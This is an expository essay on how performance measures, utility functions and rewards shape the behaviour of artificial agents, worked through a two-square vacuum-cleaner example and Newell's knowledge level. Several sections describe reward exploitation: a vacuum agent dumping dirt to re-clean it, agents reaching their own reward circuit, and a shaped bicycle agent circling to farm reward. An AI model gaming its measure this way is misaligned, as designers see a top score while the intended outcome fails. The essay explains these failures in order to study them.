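# How performance measures bound the behaviour of artificial agents

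## What a performance measure is

In artificial intelligence, a performance measure is a standard for scoring how well an agent does. For a chess program it might be the number of wins, and for an automated taxi it might be a weighted combination of safety, speed, comfort, legality and profit. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian trace the underlying idea of rational choice to Aristotle's ethics and Mill's utilitarianism, and credit Ramsey, and then von Neumann and Morgenstern, with formalising it in decision theory. AI researchers adopted it as a design principle, in which the designer chooses a measure and then builds the agent that scores best on it. Inferring what the agent will do requires premises beyond the measure itself.

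### Agents, environments and programs

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI (1995), sets out most of the vocabulary. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels, a gripper or a screen (later editions call these actuators). A percept is what the sensors report at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have reported so far. The environment could in principle be the whole universe, but in practice it is the part whose state the designer cares about, and which affects the agent's percepts and is affected by its actions. The definition of an agent is deliberately loose. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 after the keystrokes "2 + 2 =", though this would not help anyone understand the calculator.

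The agent function gives the agent's action for every possible percept sequence. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides on the textbook, writes it as f: P* → A, from the set of percept sequences to the set of actions. The agent program is the code that produces those actions on a machine, and it can be vastly smaller than the function it implements. The textbook's standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. With four possible percepts, there are 1,398,100 percept sequences of up to ten steps, and a full table of the agent function needs a line for each. A one-sentence program covers them all: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

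### A standard outside the agent

Russell and Norvig judge an agent's actions by their consequences, since a table of the actions does not show whether they are any good. The actions take the environment through a sequence of states, and the performance measure scores that sequence.

One might instead ask the agent how satisfied it is with its own work. Russell and Norvig reject this because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and then decide that they never wanted it. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* draws the consequence: an agent scored on its own opinion could achieve perfect rationality just by believing that it had performed perfectly. The measure therefore applies to states of the environment and not to states of the agent. If a vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor fails and registers a spotless floor, the score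 still depends on the floor. (Some agents can interfere with the apparatus that computes their score, which brings the difficulty back in another form.)

Russell and Subramanian give this a formal statement. A function U assigns a real number to every history of environment states. If effects(f, E) is the history that results when agent function f operates in environment E, the value of f is

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)).

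The performance measure U lies outside both the agent and the environment, and defines the problem the designer has to solve. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face multiplies the agent's value in each possible environment by the probability of that environment, then adds up the results.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* attributes U to the designer or the users, because machines have no desires of their own. Choosing U takes some thought even for a machine that cleans floors. Measuring the dirt collected in the first hour of the day favours machines that start fast, even if they do little afterwards. Measuring average cleanliness over the day can give the same score to a cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time and to one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Which of these is better depends on what people want,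 and cannot be settled by the theory of rational action.

### Rational action

Once the measure is in place, what it is rational to do at a given moment depends on four things: the measure, the percept sequence so far, the agent's prior knowledge of the environment, and the actions it can perform. A rational agent, in Russell and Norvig's definition, takes whatever action it can expect to maximise the measure, given its percepts and its built-in knowledge. The value of an action now usually depends on what the agent does later, so it is cleaner to write the definition for a whole policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation:

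π* = arg max over π of E[ U(h) | π, K ].

Here h is the history of environment states, K is the agent's prior knowledge, and π ranges over the policies that use only the available actions and the percepts received so far.

An action's rationality depends on its expected score rather than its actual outcome. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falling from an airliner kills him. He acted rationally because he could not have foreseen the door. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking also does not perceive the approaching truck, but acts irrationally, because looking first was an available action with a higher expected score.

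The same program can be rational in one setting and irrational in another. The one-sentence vacuum program does as well as any other if the measure awards a point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, clean squares stay clean, and the agent knows the layout. If dirt comes back, a better agent rechecks the squares occasionally, and if the layout is unknown, it has to explore. Computation time also limits agents. Russell and Subramanian argue that in any non-trivial environment no real program implements the ideal agent function, because the next percept arrives before the program has worked out the best action.

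### Good performance without an internal measure

The definition does not require the agent to contain the measure. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a calculator's square-root function. The percept is a positive number x, the action is to display a number z, and the measure requires a positive z whose square equals x, accurate to about fifteen decimal places. The program uses Newton's method, starting with z = 1 and repeatedly replacing z by z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² and x differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵. The code never scores possible displays and picks the highest, yet the agent does about as well as the measure allows. Russell and Norvig accordingly leave the measure out of their skeleton agent program, because observers apply it from outside.

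One could object that the stopping test, which checks z² against x, already contains a criterion of success. A lookup table avoids this objection, though it is less practical. It stores an answer for each input it covers, such as 1.048808848170152 for 1.1, and returns that answer without testing anything.

Other agents do contain a version of the measure, for example as a utility function, an internal score the agent uses to compare its options. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes such a function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure", and adds that the internal and external scores must agree.

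### Two squares, ten steps

We can calculate with these definitions in a slightly richer vacuum world. Both squares start dirty, and the agent starts on A. At each of ten steps, it takes one of five actions: Left, Right, Suck, NoOp (do nothing) or Dump, which puts one load of collected dirt back on the current square. Suck always works, clean squares stay clean unless the agent dumps dirt on them, and walls keep the agent within the two squares. The agent senses only the square it is on, and it knows these rules.

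Dump is in the list because of a loophole. In a footnote of 1995 Russell and Norvig warned that if one measures success by the dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load each morning and quickly clean it up. In later editions the agent tips its own dirt back on the floor. Roli's slides list two candidate measures that bear on this, and fitted to the ten-step world they become:

- M1: one point for each dirty square that the agent sucks clean.
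- M2: after each step, one point per clean square, less one point if the action was a move (Left or Right, even when the wall stops it).

The table compares a program that cleans both squares and stops with the one-sentence program given earlier, which keeps moving between the squares after they are clean.

| Step | Clean and stop | M1 | M2 | Shuttle | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suck | 1 | 1 | Suck | 1 | 1 |
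| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Suck | 1 | 2 | Suck | 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 10, each | NoOp | 0 | 2 | Left or Right | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 17 | | 2 | 10 |

Both programs score 2 points under M1, but their scores under M2 differ by seven points. No program can score more than 17 under M2 from this start, because the agent cannot have both squares clean before step 3 and must make one penalised move to clean them both. Neither program is the best available under M1, since an agent with Dump can score again on the same dirt.

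### Rewards, returns and regret

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, usually breaks the measure into steps. At each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the sum of the rewards over time is the return. M2 already has this form: its entries in the table are rewards, and 17 and 10 are returns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as the expected return,

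V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s and a are the state and action at each step, and the optimal policy is the one that maximises this value.

In a task with no last step, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now, then has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Discounting can also change which policy scores best. Suppose the vacuum agent has just cleaned A. Under M2, staying put earns 1 at every step, while crossing to B earns 0, and cleaning it then brings 2 at every later step. If γ is one half or less, the later gain never outweighs the point lost in crossing, so the best policy under discounted M2 cleans A and leaves B dirty. That policy's undiscounted total is 10.

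Not every measure breaks up into rewards this neatly. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a received number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis assumes. Given any utility on histories, one can always pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility which that step brings about, but the payment may then depend on everything that has happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount factor of the same kind, exists exactly when preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, satisfy five axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied four:

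- completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it;
- continuity: some lottery between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as one that lies between them.

Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. A designer who cares only whether the floor stays clean for five steps in a row violates this axiom. Four clean steps and no steps at all are equally worthless to this designer, but adding a clean step to the front of each makes the first history a success and leaves the second a failure.

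Completeness is also a substantial assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. However, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) reports efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward based on the latest step can express a given task, and construct that reward if it exists. M1 and M2 do not raise this problem, provided that whoever computes the points can see both squares.

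A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best available policy. Under M2, the shuttling program has a regret of 17 − 10 = 7. This number depends on the unit of reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten but does not change the optimal policy.

### Intended and stated measures

A regret of 7 is bad only if M2 is the right measure. The intended measure is the standard by which the designer would judge the result. The stated measure, or proxy, is what the designer writes down, or a machine learns or computes, in place of the intended measure. Regret in the strict sense is calculated using the intended measure, whatever score the agent was built to raise.

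Suppose the designer of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor without needless driving (M2) but writes down M1. This is a natural mistake. Russell and Norvig observed in 1995 that how clean the floor is matters more than how much dirt the agent has collected, but that weighing the dirt is easier. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* repeats Norbert Wiener's warning that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one we really desire. It calls the failure the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food and family. It advises designers to specify what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. Most of the book still assumes that the designer has specified the measure correctly.

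A measure bounds behaviour if it rules some behaviour out. M2 alone rules out nothing. It assigns a total to every sequence of ten actions, down to −10 for an agent that moves at every step and never sucks, and the shuttling program keeps shuttling even though it loses a point with each crossing. Shuttling and dumping are both ruled out if we also assume that the agent maximises expected M2 and knows the rules of its world. If either assumption fails, the agent may do both. The question is therefore what behaviour a measure rules out, for which agents, and on what assumptions.

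## Where the measure enters each type of agent

Performance measures affect agents partly through how people build them. *Intelligent Agents* lists four basic designs in order of increasing generality: simple reflex agents, reflex agents that keep a model of the world, goal-based agents and utility-based agents. People use the performance measure to give both kinds of reflex agent a set of rules, goal-based agents a test for success, and utility-based agents a score for whole histories.

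We can quantify the difference in the two-square vacuum world. As before, the agent has ten steps and starts on A with both squares dirty. The designer intends M2 (clean squares minus moves) but may write down M1 (dirty squares sucked clean).

### Simple reflex agents

A simple reflex agent chooses each action from the current percept alone, using condition–action rules of the form "if the situation is this, do that". The vacuum cleaner needs three:

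```
function REFLEX-VACUUM(location, status)
    if status = Dirty then return Suck
    if location = A then return Right
    if location = B then return Left
```

People have to specify the rules, along with any processing that turns raw sensor readings into conditions such as Dirty. In an automated taxi, image processing might establish that the car in front is braking, and a rule would connect that condition to the taxi's own brakes. The program does not contain the performance measure. The designer works out beforehand which action serves the measure in each situation and writes only those actions into the rules. The 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives an extreme example, a clock whose manufacturer foresees that the owner will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The intelligence behind the clock's correct behaviour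 would seem to belong to its designer.

A rule can still contain a number that comes from the measure. An exercise for *Intelligent Agents* describes a thermostat that turns a furnace on when the temperature is at least three degrees below the setting and off when it is at least three degrees above, and asks which type of agent this is. "Simple reflex" seems the best answer, because the action depends only on the current temperature and the setting. The thermostat never predicts what the furnace will do to the room, although turning the dial looks like giving it a new goal. An owner who started to care about fuel bills as well as warmth would have to write new rules.

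The same goes for the vacuum cleaner. Under M2 its three rules score 10 out of a possible 17, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. The program contains nothing about the penalty for moving, so the designer has to rethink the problem and revise the rules by hand. Here it is enough to make the agent do nothing when it finds B clean. It then stops once both squares are clean, and scores 17.

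That revision relies on the agent always starting on A. If it starts on B, it cleans B and then stays there for nine steps while A remains dirty, scoring 10. No set of rules based only on the current percept can score 17 from both starting squares, because the agent must stay on a clean B if it started on A but leave it if it started on B.

When a reflex agent errs, it repeats the same wrong action every time the same percept occurs. Suppose the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor and can sense only Dirty or Clean. *Intelligent Agents* points out that a rule of moving left from every clean square then fails forever if the agent starts on A. Under M2 this agent sucks once, pushes against the wall for nine steps and scores 1. It would do better to choose its direction by flipping a coin whenever it senses Clean, which takes it to the other square in two steps on average. Russell and Norvig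 consider this a useful trick for a simple agent, but say that in most cases a more sophisticated deterministic agent does much better.

### Model-based reflex agents

A model-based reflex agent also acts on rules, but it applies them to an internal record of the world, which it updates as it goes. For the vacuum cleaner, two entries are enough:

```
record[A], record[B]: initially Unknown

function MODEL-BASED-VACUUM(location, status)
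    record[location] ← status
    if status = Dirty then
        record[location] ← Clean        (because Suck always works)
        return Suck
    if record[A] = Clean and record[B] = Clean then return NoOp
    if location = A then return Right
    if location = B then return Left
```

The agent sucks on A, records A as clean, and moves right because it has no information about B yet. It then sucks on B. At step 4 both entries read Clean, so it stops. It scores 17, and the same program also scores 17 when it starts on B.

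Besides the rules, designers now have to specify how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions affect it. *Intelligent Agents* gives two examples for a taxi: an overtaking car will generally be closer behind than it was a moment ago, and turning the steering wheel clockwise turns the car to the right. The vacuum program assumes that Suck always works and that clean squares stay clean. Neither assumption concerns what is desirable. Only the designer knows the performance measure, and it still affects the agent through the rules the designer writes.

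However, the measure does determine what the agent needs to keep track of. Russell and Norvig call an environment effectively fully observable if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and relevance, they add, depends on the performance measure. If moves carry no penalty, an agent on a clean square can check the other one without losing points, so it doesn't need to know the other's state in advance. If the measure instead deducts a point for each move, the other square's state becomes relevant, and sensors that were adequate before no longer are, because they don't detect it. The designer can compensate by adding memory or a better sensor. If the percept covered both squares, a simple reflex agent could use the rule "if both are clean, do nothing" and score 17 without remembering anything.

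An agent can also need memory because two different situations produce the same percept. An exercise in the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* has a vacuum robot that earns 100 points for each piece of dirt, loses 1 point per action, and loses 1,000 points if it turns itself off away from home. A later exercise is to explain why no reflex agent can return home and shut itself off. It can't because standing at home on a clean square produces the same percept before the work as after it. If a rule turns the robot off on that percept, the robot may shut down before it starts cleaning, and without such a rule it never turns itself off there.

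Internal state can also hold something like a purpose. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a taxi that is driving home and has a rule to fill up on the way if the tank is less than half full. "Driving home" is a fact about the taxi's internal state, since the taxi could be at the same place and time with a different destination. But it influences behaviour only through the rules that mention it. If the owner wants a different trade-off between fuel and time, someone has to rewrite those rules.

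When the model is wrong, the agent chooses actions that suit the world as the model describes it. Suppose dirt falls on A just before step 6. The model-based agent is standing on B with A recorded as clean, so it never goes back to check, and its total drops from 17 to 12. The simple reflex agent still scores 10, because it finds the dirt on its next visit and cleans it in a step it would otherwise have spent on a needless crossing. The model-based agent still scores higher over ten steps, but unlike the simple reflex agent, it leaves a square dirty. How much an agent can lose through a wrong model depends on how wrong the model is, and there are bounds on this loss.

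### Goal-based agents

A reflex agent cannot use its model to ask what would happen if it did something else. A goal-based agent can. It has a goal test, which sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and it searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will pass. *Intelligent Agents* presents this design as a diagram and leaves the code as an exercise. One way to write it is:

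```
function GOAL-BASED(percept)
    state ← UPDATE(state, last action, percept, model)
    if GOAL-TEST(state) then return NoOp
    if plan is empty then
        plan ← SEARCH(state, model, actions, GOAL-TEST)
    return the next action in plan
```

For a goal-based agent, people specify the goal test, the model and the available actions, and the search determines what the agent does. If the taxi is following a car whose brake lights come on, a reflex agent brakes because it has a rule for brake lights. A goal-based agent predicts that the car in front will slow down, and finds that only braking achieves the goal of not hitting it.

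A goal-based agent is less efficient than a reflex agent, but it needs much less rewriting when the measure or the world changes. To send a goal-based taxi somewhere else, we give it the new destination as its goal. A reflex taxi's rules for when to turn and when to go straight work for only one destination, so they must all be replaced. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes all the behaviour that depends on that estimate, whereas the designer of a reflex taxi would have to revise many separate rules.

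The weakness of this design is that a plan can only pass or fail a goal test. Suppose the designer of the vacuum cleaner replaces M2 with the goal "both squares clean by step ten". A plan that cleans both squares immediately and then stops passes this test and scores 17 under M2. A plan that idles for seven steps and then does Suck, Right, Suck also passes, but scores 3. The worst passing plan, in which the agent makes seven useless moves before it starts cleaning, scores −4.

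Goals routinely leave plans tied, as here, and the search procedure then determines which one the agent follows. A search that examines short plans before long ones finds the three-step plan, and the agent scores 17. If a search instead follows each line of actions to the ten-step limit before backing up, the plan it returns depends on which action it tries first at every step. If it tries NoOp first, the plan includes seven idle steps. If it tries Left first, the agent pushes against the wall seven times before cleaning and scores −4. If it tries Suck first, the agent sucks eight times on A, cleans B only at the last step, and scores 10. The order in which the programmer listed the actions can therefore change the score by up to 14 points, though the programmer surely did not intend that order as a preference among plans.

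The designer could tighten the test, for example by requiring both squares to be clean by step three with no moves afterwards, which picks out the best plan in this small world. But to write that test, the designer first had to work out the best plan, as the designer of a reflex agent does. And if Suck fails once and the agent needs a second try, every remaining plan fails the test, which does not rank a nearly clean floor above a filthy one. The 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* says that in some cases a utility function can be translated into a set of goals that produces identical decisions. Someone still has to do that translation, and redo it when the measure changes.

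### Utility-based agents

A utility-based agent has a score for every outcome and not just a pass mark. It considers what it could do, uses its model to predict the possible results with their probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

```
function UTILITY-BASED(percept)
    belief ← UPDATE(belief, last action, percept, model)
    for each policy π for the remaining steps
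        EU(π) ← sum over histories h of P(h | π, belief, model) × U(h)
    return the action that the best π gives now
```

Here U is the utility function, and belief is the agent's estimate of the current state. M2 penalises moves, so U has to score histories that include the actions, not just the final state of the floor. If the agent knows that both squares are dirty and that its actions always work, a policy is a sequence of ten actions. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 of these, few enough for a computer to score them all. The best is Suck, Right, Suck and then seven NoOps, which scores 17. For a taxi, there are too many possibilities to score them all.

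*Intelligent Agents* describes two kinds of cases where goals are inadequate but a utility function still supports a rational decision. In one, goals conflict, as speed and safety do for a taxi, and the utility function specifies the trade-off. In the other, the agent cannot be certain of achieving any of its goals, so it must weigh each goal's chance of success against its importance.

Both occur in the vacuum world if the agent does not know whether B is dirty. Let p be its probability that B is dirty, and suppose it has just cleaned A, with nine steps left. Crossing loses 1 point. If B is dirty, the agent can clean it at step 3 and gain an extra point at each of the eight steps from 3 to 10. The expected gain from crossing is therefore 8p − 1, and the agent should cross only if p is greater than 1/8. A goal-based agent that must verify that the floor is clean would cross whatever the value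 of p.

The right action can also depend on the time. Another exercise for *Intelligent Agents* is to show this for a measure that stops counting after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent is on A, which is clean, knows that B is dirty, and has k steps left. Crossing to clean B gains k − 1 points and loses 1, so the net score is positive if k is three or more, zero if k is two, and −1 if k is one. The state of the floor is the same in each case, so a reflex rule that ignores the time left cannot choose correctly in all of them.

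When the measure changes, people replace U and leave the rest of the program alone. Russell and Norvig say that an agent with an explicit utility function can use a general-purpose algorithm that does not depend on the specific function. Suppose the floor is delicate and M2 now deducts 10 points for each move. Moving to B loses 10 points and gains 8, so the best policy is to clean A and stay there, for a total of 10. In the table comparing the designs, the utility-based agent receives each column's measure as its U, while the other programs stay the same. The goal-based agent aims for two clean squares and uses the search that prefers short plans.

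| Program | M2 | M2 with moves at 10 points | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | 10 | −62 | 2 |
| Model-based reflex | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Goal-based | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Utility-based | 17 | 10 | 5 |

The simple reflex agent makes eight moves, so the higher penalty for moving greatly lowers its score. The model-based and goal-based agents score only 2 points below the best policy, but they lose those points because they have no way to represent the new penalty. Their designers would have to notice the change and work out that B is no longer worth cleaning.

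### Learning agents

Any of these designs can become a learning agent. *Intelligent Agents* divides such an agent into four parts. The performance element takes in percepts and chooses actions, which is all that the other designs do. A critic judges the results by a fixed performance standard, and a learning element uses this feedback to modify the performance element. A problem generator suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but informative, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces. The critic is necessary because percepts do not indicate success by themselves. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard that counts this as good. A taxi that gets no tips from badly shaken passengers can learn to drive more gently only if its standard counts lost tips as bad. It can learn how its brakes behave on a wet road without the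 standard, by comparing its predictions with what happens.

People's input therefore includes the critic's standard, and changing the measure means changing the standard and letting the agent learn again. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard must be fixed and should be thought of as outside the agent, because the agent must not modify it to fit its own behaviour. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, likewise has the environment produce the rewards, and it treats whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The hardware that computes the reward may be inside the robot's body, and the agent may know a good deal about how it works, but the chapter still treats the computation as external because it defines the agent's task. This convention for describing the problem does not stop a real robot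 from reaching its own reward circuit. Nor does an external standard determine what goals, if any, the agent acquires in training.

### When the measure is wrong

The utility-based agent looks successful again in the last column of the table, scoring 5 under M1 while the others score 2, but it earns those points by alternating Suck with Dump. A suck earns a point only on a dirty square and leaves the square clean, so at least one other action must come between any two scoring sucks. Ten steps therefore allow at most five points, which this plan earns, as do some others. The idea comes from the footnote in the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* about the clever agent that brings in dirt to clean up. The simple reflex agent has no rule for dumping, so it cleans each square once and then moves back and forth, scoring 2.

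M2, which measures what the designer wanted, reverses the order. The dumping agent has one clean square after each odd-numbered step and none after each even-numbered one, so it scores 5. The simple reflex agent scores 10, and the model-based agent 17. The gaps are wider over 1,000 steps. Under M1, the dumping agent scores 500 and the reflex agent 2. Under M2, the dumping agent also scores 500, but the reflex agent scores 1,000 and the model-based agent 1,997.

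The dumping agent's reasoning and model are both sound. The same program found the best policy under M2, and it has now found a best policy under M1. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the general pattern: if an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if we care about one of them. M1 depends on how often the agent cleans a dirty square, but not on how long the square stays clean. In the plan that alternates Suck and Dump, no square stays clean for more than one step.

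A goal-based agent can also exploit a bad measure, but it has less reason to continue once it has achieved its goal. If its goal is to "collect two loads of dirt", Suck, Dump, Suck achieves it in three steps, as does Suck, Right, Suck. If its search tries Dump before Right, the agent cleans A twice, then stops without dumping again. This leaves B dirty and scores 9 under M2.

So agents that compute more of their behaviour from the measure adapt better when it is right and exploit it more when it is wrong. This needs two qualifications. First, the agent must have an action that exploits the error, and must know what the action does. The 1995 exercise with the home-going robot also rewards the robot for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, which is much the same mistake as M1. But that robot can only go forward, turn, suck and switch itself off. It cannot put dirt back, so the mistake does no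 harm, though the same measure would be dangerous if the robot also had a Dump action.

Second, the amount of computation that uses the measure matters wherever it happens, including before the agent starts work. Consider a simple reflex agent with two rules: if the square is dirty, suck; if it is clean, dump. It has no model, goal or utility function, yet it scores 5 under M1. A human designer would be unlikely to write the second rule, but a learning element whose critic applies M1 might well find it once the problem generator had suggested trying Dump on a clean square. The finished agent would be as simple as the shuttling one, and we could not tell from its type that a search had shaped its rules to fit the wrong measure.

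Hand-written rules are not necessarily a safe choice when we are unsure of the measure, because they can depend on assumptions that turn out to be false. *Intelligent Agents* describes how a dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs, and fetches a ball of dung from a nearby heap to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away during the trip back, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Its behaviour assumes that the ball is still there, and fails completely when it isn't. An agent that checked whether the entrance was plugged could go back for another ball.

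The sphex wasp does somewhat better than the beetle because she responds to a change in her situation, but she cannot learn that her plan is failing. The female drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. Russell and Norvig report that she will repeat this even after dozens of interventions.

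Failures of hand-written rules can be as serious as those of an optimising agent. A taxi with a simple rule for brake lights may be unable to tell from a single image whether an older car in front is braking. *Intelligent Agents* notes that the taxi would then either brake continuously or never brake at all. An agent that follows hand-written rules does not search for flaws in the measure, but it relies on its designer having foreseen every situation that matters.

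The two kinds of failure differ in how easy they are to detect. The vacuum cleaner that pushes against the wall scores 1 under both M1 and M2, so a designer who monitors either number will see that something is wrong. The dumping agent gets the highest possible score under M1, so a designer who monitors only M1 would think it was the best vacuum cleaner unless they inspected the floor.

| Design | What people supply | Where errors enter | Typical failure |
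|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Condition–action rules | The designer's advance reasoning; situations that the sensors cannot tell apart | Repeats a wrong action: pushes against the wall and scores 1 under M2 |
| Model-based reflex | Rules and a world model | The rules; false or outdated entries in the model | Acts for a world that has changed: ignores new dirt on A and scores 12 |
| Goal-based | A goal test, a world model and a list of actions | Parts of the measure that the goal omits; the model | Achieves the goal in an unwanted way: idles for seven steps and scores 3 |
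| Utility-based | A utility function, a world model with probabilities and a list of actions | The utility function; the model | Raises the stated score at the expense of the intended one: sucks and dumps, for 5 under M1 and 5 under M2 |
| Learning | A standard for the critic, a learning method and an initial program | The standard; the experience the agent learns from | Learns behaviour that only the critic would approve of: acquires a rule for dumping on clean squares |

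## How much behaviour a measure fixes

A performance measure may not fully determine an agent's behaviour, even if the measure is exactly right and the agent knows how its world works and optimises perfectly. This is because several courses of action can be equally good.

### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) asked how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour without looking at its program. Computer scientists describe a machine at several levels, from electronic devices through logic circuits up to programs. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level, at which an agent has only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality, under which the agent selects any action that it knows will bring about one of its goals.

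"Selects" has a special sense here. A selected action joins a set of candidates, and the agent performs one of them. The principle often leaves more than one candidate, so Newell added supplementary rules:

- Equipotence of acceptable actions: if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both. The goal itself does not rank a quick way above a slow one.
- Preference for joint goal satisfaction: if the agent has two goals, only the actions that serve both remain candidates. A general goal such as saving effort can narrow the choice in this way.
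- Goal preferences: if no action serves both goals, the agent needs a preference between them.
- Uncertainty: if the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it needs a further principle, such as maximising expected value or minimising the greatest possible loss.

Newell then argued that no extension of the list would determine the action in every case. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he must marry if he opens it. The woman is the princess's rival. The princess knows which door is which and signals to her lover to open one of them, but the story ends without revealing what is behind it. An observer who knew everything that the princess knew and wanted still could not tell which door she chose. Newell attributed this to the princess's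 conflicting goals, not to a gap in the observer's theory.

He therefore calls the knowledge-level description radically incomplete, since whole ranges of behaviour may make sense only in terms of the program. The goal-based vacuum cleaner was a small example, because its score depended on the order in which the programmer listed its actions, and that order is neither a goal nor knowledge.

Newell argues in a footnote that a utility function fills the gap only by positing a complete set of preferences over all situations, which "actually abandons the enterprise" of connecting actions to goals through knowledge. His objection has some force when we choose the reward after watching the agent. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that any policy with one fixed action per state is the only optimal one if the reward is 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. We can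 therefore fit a reward to any such policy, and saying that the agent maximises it predicts nothing new. However, a measure that the designer fixes in advance, such as M2, does rule out some behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar idea, the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he held that the knowledge level is as real as the levels below it, while Dennett held that the stance belongs to the observer who adopts it. This disagreement hardly affects what we can predict from a measure, because on either view we can predict a choice only to the extent that rationality determines it.

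### Tied plans

In the vacuum world, 181 of the 9,765,625 possible plans reach the maximum of 5 points under M1 (dirty squares sucked clean), assuming that Dump does nothing when the agent has no dirt to dump. Although these plans tie under M1, their scores under M2 (clean squares minus moves) range from 4 to 14.

| Plan | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then Suck and Dump in turn, ending with Suck | 5 | 4 |
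| Suck and Dump in turn, ending with Dump | 5 | 5 |
| Suck, Right, Suck; then Dump, Suck three times; then NoOp | 5 | 14 |
| Suck, Right, Suck; then NoOp seven times | 2 | 17 |

In the first plan, the agent bumps into the wall and then alternately cleans and dirties square A until time runs out. In the third, it cleans both squares before it starts dumping dirt, so one square stays clean for the rest of the run. A perfect optimiser of M1 could follow either plan, and we would have to know how its program breaks ties to predict which. Under M2, the best of these plans scores 14 of the 17 available points and the worst scores 4.

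Newell's rule about joint goals applies here. Suppose the agent also wants to move as little as possible, a preference that is already part of M2. Only 21 of the 181 plans involve no moves. In all 21, the agent stays on A and never cleans B, so they score only 5 or 6 under M2. The extra goal makes behaviour more predictable but eliminates the plans the designer would have liked best.

M2 also leaves ties, since exactly 128 plans score 17. They all begin with Suck, Right, Suck, and in each of the seven remaining steps the agent either does nothing or sucks at a clean floor. The difference doesn't matter if M2 is exactly right, but a designer who finds the pointless suction annoying cares about something that M2 leaves out.

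A score of 17 also does not determine what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Two programs can follow the same plan from this start, but if they found B already clean, one might stop while the other drove back and forth.

### Different rewards, the same best policies

Different measures can also lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten was one example. A less obvious one is reward shaping, in which designers add rewards to guide a learning agent towards its goal.

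Shaping can produce unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

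Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal just past the right-hand end. Each step between neighbouring positions earns −1, and the final step into the goal earns 100, so going straight there from the first position earns 97. If each step to the right that ends short of the goal also earns a bonus of 3, the direct route earns 106. But a step right followed by a step left then earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this as often as it likes, so it always gains by delaying its arrival.

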